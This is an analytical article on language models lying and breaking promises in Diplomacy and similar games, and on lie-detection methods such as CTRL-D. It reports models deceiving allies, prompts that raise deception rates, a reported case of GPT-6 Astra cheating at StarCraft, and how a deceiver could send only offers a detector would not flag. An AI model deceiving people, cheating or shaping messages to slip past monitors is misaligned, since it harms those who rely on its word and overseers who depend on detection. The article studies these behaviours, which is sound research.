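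Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) concludes that the best models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". They did not learn in the usual sense, since the games did not change the models. The games also do not show that o3 won because it lied. It was also unusually good at giving valid orders when it had many units, and in the later benchmark it did well even when nobody could talk.

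The later data do fit the account of Claude Opus 4 in one respect. As most models gained centres, they came to rate all the other powers as enemies, but Claude Opus 4 was the exception.

### Counting broken promises

*Democratizing Diplomacy* counts the promises that four models broke when each played eight games as France. One copy of GPT-4o found the promises in the messages and sorted them by type. A second copy compared them with France's next orders. The table shows the share of each type that each model broke.

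| Model | Defence (such as a non-aggression pact) | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. The paper calls these figures betrayal rates and suggests that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom.

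Many of the broken promises of support could be failed attempts to help. The list of possible orders in the prompt includes support for a model's own units but not for another player's, so the model has to work out those orders itself. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of all orders in the benchmark games. The judge counts a failure to give promised support as a broken promise, so a model that tried to help but got the order wrong would appear to have broken its word.

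Joint attacks have a similar problem. The first judge treats a remark like "Let's attack Germany" as a promise, and the second checks only the next set of orders, so an attack that comes a turn later can count as a betrayal.

Promises of defence and neutrality are better evidence, because a player usually has to do something hostile to break them. Kimi-K2 broke about half of its defensive promises and Gemini about a fifth. Kimi-K2 also promised more joint attacks, but this explains little of the gap between their overall rates. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, but broken each type as often as it actually did, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

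Even these figures are rough because they come from only eight games. To check the judge, the researchers ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three randomness settings. The three runs agreed 84% of the time, but runs of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. Like Wongkamjan and colleagues' count for Cicero, this count can't distinguish promises that were false when made from plans that changed later, although the harness records the agents' private intentions, which would help.

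One of the paper's case studies shows why that matters. Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy in fall 1906 to pull back its armies or face war. Italy complied, and Kimi-K2 invaded in spring 1908. Its diary entry from 1908 gives military reasons for the attack, but we can't infer from it what Kimi-K2 intended in 1906. Kimi-K2 behaved very differently against o3. Playing Turkey, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, lost its remaining centres by fall 1905, and then passed intelligence to the player who had eliminated it. The researchers think Kimi-K2 judges the strength of its opponents, but two games with different powers and positions can't establish that.

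### People and models in a conquest game

Nobody has counted people's broken promises with the same Diplomacy harness, so a 50% rate is hard to interpret. Wongkamjan and colleagues' figures for people are shares of all messages, not of promises. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison, using a simpler game they designed based on Risk.

Four players fight over 12 territories. Each secretly aims to control two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn they can start one private conversation of up to eight messages, and they can place troops on another player's territory to help that player. As in Diplomacy, agreements are not binding.

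Forty people from the University of California, Berkeley played 82 games, each against three language models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with models only. They used six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, separately.

| | People | Average of the six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
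| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with deception | – | 20.2% | 31.2% |

The abstract describes people as "significantly less reliable partners" than the models, but the data support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference between people and the average model has a p-value of 0.43, so it may well be due to chance. People also made different promises from the models, and hardly ever offered troops, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, people kept only about two thirds of their agreements, so a model that breaks a third of its promises in such a game behaves much as people do.

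Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the average model but also deceived more often. The two rates measure different things. A program checked whether players did what they had agreed to do. GPT-5.2 judged deception by reading the conversation and the player's private written reasons, looking for lies, misleading statements or bad-faith hiding of important intentions. In one of the paper's examples, a player counts as deceptive for hiding an objective that conflicts with its partner's, although the rules make objectives secret. Human players have no deception rate because they didn't write down private reasons.

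### What one sentence in the prompt can do

O'Neill and colleagues then added a sentence or two of strategy advice to the models' prompts and played 162 games with each version.

| Added advice | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 70.6% | 22.2% |
| Keep negotiating with one partner | 7.4% | 77.0% | 16.7% |
| Ask for help with troops | 22.9% | 69.6% | 30.9% |
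| Propose deals that favour you | 30.3% | 63.9% | 30.9% |
| Use deception when necessary | 83.0% | 62.2% | 32.7% |

The same six models deceived in 7% to 83% of negotiations. They also deceived less when advised to stick with one partner and more when advised to bargain hard, even though this advice didn't mention honesty.

The advice to deceive quadrupled deception but lowered the share of agreements kept by only eight percentage points. The models must have misled each other mostly without breaking agreements, such as by hiding their aims or overstating how much a deal would help the other side. Measuring only broken promises would have missed most of the increase in deception.

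Deception helped models win, but hardly more than the honest alternatives did. Models that asked for troops won 30.9% of their games with almost no extra deception, about three fewer wins in 162 games than the deceptive models. All the opponents in these tests were language models, which accept most deals they are offered, so people might have punished the deceivers more.

### How people and models word their messages

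Models also negotiate differently from people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares how the two groups use eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about others, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and giving personal thoughts. A small language model labelled the messages from about 4,000 human games, and its labels on a sample of 128 messages agreed moderately well with those of three experts.

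All eight tactics were positively correlated with gaining centres, and discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24. These correlations probably reflect how much people write more than which tactics work. The number of sentences a player sent was strongly correlated with every tactic, and players in a good position have more reason to keep talking. Eventual winners used the tactics more often than losers with the same number of centres, but they may also have been better players in other ways.

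The researchers then took 1,000 conversations from human games and had three small models write the next reply. The models gave less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human style. An 8-billion-parameter model trained mainly for reasoning in math and coding differed most from it, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information.

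Fine-tuning on 18,420 human messages brought all three models closer to the human pattern. Li and colleagues chose messages from turns in which the writer gained centres, as examples of effective negotiation. These could include reassuring messages sent just before a successful stab. The eight tactics don't cover whether a message is true, so a model could score as more human-like while also learning to lie as people do. The three models never played a full game, so we don't know whether the human style would help them win.

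### Does the rate belong to the model?

If lying were a stable trait, a model that lied often in one game would lie often in others. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested three frontier models in six different games of ten rounds each. In every round, a model wrote a private plan, then publicly announced what it would do, then acted. Because the plan came first, it can show whether the model already intended to go back on its announcement when making it.

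When a model broke a promise, its private plan usually already included the deviation. In the conditions with the most deception, this was true of more than 90% of deviations. For GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the figure was above 96% in two of the games, the Diners game and El Farol. In El Farol, players decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only if most others stay away, so a player gains by going after everybody else has promised to stay home.

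The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding talk. In groups that mixed the two, this produced a payoff gap that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, so the losing models did not learn to discount what they heard. When two models both treat announcements as non-binding, a broken one misleads neither of them, but it is still counted as broken.

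The method required a plan before every announcement, which may have encouraged premeditation. Several of the same researchers tested this possibility in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues). The study placed copies of GPT-5.4 in a simulated settlement, where the copies gathered resources and could write freely or not at all. The prompts did not mention strategy or deception. Groups had shared, competing or mixed goals.

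When the agents shared a goal, 28.65% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% when they competed. Agents with a shared goal mostly deceived on impulse, with about four rounds of unplanned deception for every round of planned deception. Among competitors, the ratio was almost exactly the reverse. The competitors planned more but wrote less, and hoarded resources instead. In 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception, no agent sent a deceptive message, because the plan was to withhold information.

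An invented example shows how far the measure can change the result. Two agents each have 100 chances to write:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 100 | 40 |
| Deceptive messages | 29 | 9 |
| Silences meant to mislead | 0 | 30 |
| Deceptive share of messages | 29% | 22.5% |
| Deceptive messages per chance to write | 29% | 9% |
| Deception of either kind per chance to write | 29% | 39% |

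Agent B looks a little more honest than A by the first rate, much more honest by the second and less honest by the third. Cicero's silences before an attack raise the same difficulty. The Diplomacy harness's count of broken promises leaves out such silences, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's low rate might reflect honesty or just fewer commitments that a judge could check.

Models differ in these studies, and Kimi-K2 may really be more likely than other models to break non-aggression pacts. But a model's lying rate means very little unless it is reported with the game, the prompt and the definition of lying.

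### Skill at lying in newer games

Recent tests mostly use games in which one side has to lie, so they measure how well a model deceives rather than whether it chooses to. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a hidden evil team tries to kill the good players before they identify and execute its leader, the Demon. Patel concludes that AIs "are now good enough to run a conspiracy" but still have limits in long-term strategy.

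*El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026) gives the results of Patel's 386 games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. If the ratings work as they do in chess, that gap means winning about 92% of the time. The rating doesn't show how much of the lead comes from bluffing, since good players also have to see through bluffs and reason together.

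Mirakhor (2026) tries to separate these abilities in AmongUs-X, a benchmark based on the game Among Us. The study covers 21 model families and more than 8,700 games. The program pauses the players' meetings at fixed points and queries each agent about its beliefs, so researchers can check whether a lie changed anybody's mind or the liar won for some other reason.

Rankings can also depend on the length of a match. *So Long Sucker*, a post from January 2026, reports 162 matches of a four-player game that John Nash and others designed, in which a player has to betray an ally to win. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B won 67% of the short matches and Gemini 3 Flash only 9%, but in longer matches the order reversed. A reader objected that betrayal doesn't require deception, because players could agree openly on the chance that each will turn on the other, and strong players might find that honest bargaining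 works best.

### Whether behaviour in games carries over

Many people regard lying in Diplomacy as no more dishonest than bluffing in poker. The rules allow it, every player expects it, and nobody suffers outside the game. The harness also tells models to achieve "world domination" and to "expand aggressively". A model that breaks a pact to capture a supply centre may be doing what its user asked, and one that refuses, as Claude Opus 4 did, may be playing badly rather than showing better character. The same model can also be honest in one game and not in another, so its conduct in Diplomacy gives little basis for predicting its conduct in office work.

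O'Neill and colleagues argue, more worryingly, that a harmless-looking game was enough to make models deceive and betray in ways they would refuse to if asked directly. If so, a model's honesty depends on how it interprets its situation, and it could mistake a real situation for a game when the other people involved haven't agreed to play one. A contract negotiation, for example, has rivals, private information and a score to maximise, much like a game, and a user could also describe it to the model as one.

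The settlement study also suggests that models can lie even without a game that encourages it. Its prompts did not ask for deception, and the agents lied even when they all had the same goal. But it was still a simulation, and the models may have treated it as fiction.

Some evidence suggests that models behave similarly across settings. In King's College London's *Shall We Play a Game*, a researcher describes simulated international crises in which GPT acted optimistically, as it had in an earlier study of simpler games. Claude was flexible and shrewd in the earlier study. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes similar results from repeated games, where OpenAI's models played generously and finished last in the final contest. These results are hard to reconcile with o3's record in Diplomacy, unless o3 differs from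 OpenAI's other models or the chance to talk changes how they play.

A model that breaks a game's rules under pressure gives more reason to doubt that it would respect limits elsewhere than a model that lies where the rules allow it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (October 2026) quoted a report that GPT-6 Astra had apparently resorted to cheating, which nobody had agreed to, when it fell behind in a tournament for AI-built StarCraft bots. This is one incident, and the frustration in the headline is a guess about the motive.

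Diplomacy could provide a similar test. After a game, researchers could ask a model which promises it had never meant to keep, and compare its answers with its diary. The rules let players lie to each other but give a model no reason to lie to the researchers.

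## Detecting lies in Diplomacy messages

Researchers can read a model's diary after a game, but a player has to decide whether to trust a message before seeing the orders. The message's wording and the sender's record of keeping agreements may help. A player can also consider whether the sender would gain by breaking its word. Researchers have tested these clues mostly on messages between people. No method has yet caught more than half of the lies without also flagging a large share of the honest messages.

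### How people write before a betrayal

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) looked for warning signs of betrayal in 145,000 messages from 249 online games. They counted two players as friends if each had repeatedly supported the other's units over at least three turns, and counted the friendship as betrayed if it ended in at least two hostile acts. They paired each betrayed friendship with one of similar length that lasted, and used only messages from before the final friendly act.

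Players who went on to betray a friend wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships, and they planned ahead less than their victims did. In one example, Austria called Germany's proposal "a perfect plan", thanked Germany warmly and then invaded. Shortly before the attack, betrayers became even more positive but less polite, while their victims made more plans and more requests. The betrayers may have been hiding their intentions, but a friend's repeated requests may also give a player a reason to end the friendship.

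These signals are weak. A program that used them distinguished betrayals from lasting friendships with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. Predicting *when* a betrayal would come was harder. The program's F-score was 0.31 out of a possible 1, while flagging every turn would have scored about 0.25, because only 14% of the turns in this test came just before a betrayal.

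Niculae and colleagues write that the program outperformed the victims, who did no better than chance. But the victims did badly because of how the researchers selected the data. A player who saw a betrayal coming would have stopped helping or attacked first, and so would not appear in the data as a victim.

### How often players spot a lie

Peskov and colleagues (2020) measured how well people detect lies in *It Takes Two to Lie*. Players in twelve games marked each message they sent as true or false, and recipients marked whether they believed it. Senders marked 842 of the 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies.

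The recipients caught about 20% of the lies, and about 25% of their suspicions were correct. That is poor, but well above the roughly 5% that random suspicion would achieve. A neural network that used the conversation and the balance of power between the two players did about as well as people, catching 17% of the lies, with 26% of its flags correct.

People did much worse in the 2024 games with Cicero, where their suspicions about each other's messages were only slightly more accurate than random guesses.

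Li and colleagues suggest that detailed talk about moves is hard to fake, because it takes analysis and gives away information. Yet about a third of the lies in the twelve games contained words like "support", "attack" or "convoy". Researchers would also have to count how many honest messages contain those words to find out whether such messages are more trustworthy than others.

Wording may reveal even less about whether a language model is lying. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied models playing Among Us, where some players secretly work against the rest. When the models deceived each other, they mostly kept giving ordinary instructions about the task instead of switching to denials or excuses. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), which looks for verbal signs of lying in models playing the similar game Werewolf, warns that earlier research on deception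 does not validate its measures for language models.

### Why rare lies cause false alarms

A program that called every message true would be right about 95% of the time and catch no lies. Researchers therefore report **recall**, the share of lies that a detector catches, and **precision**, the share of its flags that are correct. If a share p of messages are lies, and the detector flags a share r of the lies and a share f of the true messages, then

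precision = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × f].

Suppose a detector catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of true messages. In 1,000 messages with 50 lies, it catches 40 lies but also flags 95 true messages, so its precision is only 30%. If half of the messages were lies, its precision would be 89%. At a lie rate of 5%, a detector that catches a quarter of the lies must wrongly flag no more than about one true message in 700 to reach 90% precision.

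The rarity of lies also makes training difficult, because a program can score well by never predicting one. *PU-Lie* (2025), a detector built for the data from the twelve games, is designed to avoid this by treating the unlabelled messages as a mixture of lies and truths.

### The sender's record

Long friendships in Diplomacy are somewhat less likely to end than short ones, but the risk is still substantial. In the games that Niculae and colleagues studied, a friendship that had lasted two turns had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for one that had lasted ten turns or more.

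A deceiver can also build a good record on purpose. If a player trusts anyone who has kept at least 90% of their promises, an ally can keep nine promises that require little sacrifice and break the tenth when a supply centre depends on it. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) analyses this kind of strategy against opponents who predict behaviour by counting past actions. Finding even a nearly optimal deception can be computationally intractable, but the paper gives practical methods for cases where the game is small or the opponent remembers little. DeepMind's Learned Deviators behaved similarly, breaking contracts only when they gained the most by doing so.

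### Whether the sender would gain

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTRL-D, a detector that looks for offers that are too good to be true. CTRL-D first translates a message into the orders the sender requests and promises, then uses Cicero's value function to estimate how both players would do if they followed the proposal or departed from it.

In the paper's main example, Austria and Italy are allies and Turkey is threatening Serbia. Austria asks Italy to support its unit in Serbia, but really wants to take Trieste, which Italy occupies. The program predicts that Italy would otherwise attack Vienna. The paper gives only the differences between the estimated scores, so the scores in this table are invented to match them.

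| Italy's action | Austria's action | Italy's score | Austria's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Serbia | Holds, as promised | 0.200 | – |
| Attacks Vienna | Holds, as promised | 0.146 | – |
| Supports Serbia | Attacks Trieste | 0.098 | 0.150 |
| Attacks Vienna | Attacks Trieste | – | 0.139 |

CTRL-D calculates three numbers from these scores:

- **Bait** is what Italy gains by agreeing if Austria is honest: 0.200 − 0.146 = 0.054.
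- **Switch** is what Italy loses if it agrees and Austria betrays it: 0.200 − 0.098 = 0.102.
- **Edge** is how much better Austria's attack turns out if Italy has agreed: 0.150 − 0.139 = 0.011.

All three are positive, so the offer is attractive to Italy, dangerous if false, and useful to an Austria that plans to attack.

However, none of the three numbers measures whether Austria would do better by breaking its promise than by keeping it. If Austria would score 0.120 by holding, attacking raises its score by 0.030. If it would score 0.180 by holding, attacking lowers its score by 0.030, so it has no reason to lie. Bait, switch and edge are the same in both cases. The program may partly account for this when it chooses which betrayal to consider, but the paper describes that betrayal only as an action the sender might play.

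All three numbers can also be positive for honest offers, since a useful alliance usually leaves each partner somewhat exposed. A rule that flagged a message when all three numbers passed set limits caught 43% of lies, but only 14% of its flags were correct. A weighted sum of the numbers did about as well as the human players, catching 21% of lies with 25% of its flags correct.

CTRL-D therefore also uses BERT, an older language model, to turn the message's text into a numerical summary. A small neural network takes this summary and the three numbers and estimates the probability that the message is a lie.

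### Results against language-model judges

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, from the twelve games. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, which also received the board and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders. Some counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Detector | Lies caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
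|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 19 | 1 | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| CTRL-D with RoBERTa, a stronger text model | 33 | 10 | 76.7% | 41.3% |
| Llama, asked whether the sender is deceptive | about 43 | 412 | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, asked to compare the message with the predicted orders | about 5 | about 29 | 14.7% | 6.5% |

When asked directly, Llama flagged about 55% of the lies and 45% of the true messages, which is barely better than chance. It tended to treat any difference between a message and Cicero's prediction as a sign of lying, even though an honest player often has several reasonable moves. Giving it the bait, switch and edge values made it flag even more messages and lowered its precision to 8.1%. A current model might do much better.

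CTRL-D raised only one false alarm but missed three quarters of the lies. Of the 61 it missed, 41 contained no proposal that the program could turn into orders, and the program had mistranslated the other 20. Correcting those translations by hand raised recall only to 30%. The false alarm came when Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian attack on Galicia and kept its word, even though it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia.

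Each approach also caught lies that the other missed. CTRL-D flagged a message in which Russia asked Austria to leave Serbia in return for later withdrawals, but Llama did not. Llama caught a false list of German moves that CTRL-D mistranslated.

CTRL-D's 95% precision comes from only 20 flagged messages, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. Because the training and test messages came from the same twelve games, the program may have learned how particular players write when they lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report results for a version that uses only BERT's summary, so we can't tell how much the incentive estimates contributed.

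Precision fell to 73% on a separate set of messages from webDiplomacy, where CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages. Reviewers checked the flags by comparing promises with final orders. The paper doesn't report how many flags they checked, so 73% could mean eight correct out of eleven. Llama's comparison method had a precision of 28% on this set.

### Would warnings help players?

Wongkamjan and colleagues want CTRL-D to make players pause over suspicious offers, but they have not tested it in live games. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest Diplomacy experiment, in which a version of Cicero suggested moves and messages to players in a dozen games. The suggestions helped novices compete with experienced opponents. Having advice available could help even players who did not follow it, so a trial of lie warnings would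 need to separate their effect from that of simply having an adviser.

In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tested algorithmic warnings on people who watched the television show Golden Balls, in which contestants talk before deciding whether to cooperate. The algorithms predicted the contestants' choices significantly better than the viewers did. Viewers relied more on an algorithm's warning when they saw it before the video than when they saw it afterwards. A Diplomacy warning might therefore work best if it arrives with the message, before the player has formed an opinion.

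A deceptive agent with access to CTRL-D's value function could test its offers in advance and send only those that CTRL-D would not flag.

### What a message cannot reveal

A detector that classifies messages can't flag a silence, such as Cicero's before an attack. It may also miss players who mislead others using only true statements. In their 2024 study of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top players do this deliberately.

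*Age of LLM* (2026) found a similar pattern in a two-player war game for language models. The models announced that they were building a missile silo much less often than they announced other routine actions, and sometimes talked about the economy instead. They announced 48% of their missile launches. The paper doesn't claim that the models hid the silos deliberately. The researchers could see the pattern only because they had each player's actions as well as its messages.

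A promise that the sender means but later abandons contains no lie for a detector to find. Flagging one would count as a false alarm in the data from the twelve games, where senders judged their own messages, but as a success in the webDiplomacy test, where reviewers looked at the final orders. CTRL-D's two precision figures therefore measure slightly different things.

To tell a false promise from a change of plan, a monitor needs evidence of what the sender intended at the time, such as the private plans that Shi and colleagues collected before each announcement. Other players can't see these plans, but a developer or evaluator running a language model can, and can also examine the model's internal activity. In *Rift* (2026), models were told to make a user believe something false and made up their own lies. One measure of internal activity was higher for every lie than for a truthful answer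 about the same facts, and telling the models to hide their deception did not make it harder to detect. But a monitor in a real game would have no matching truthful answer to compare with the message, and all of these models were lying on instruction.
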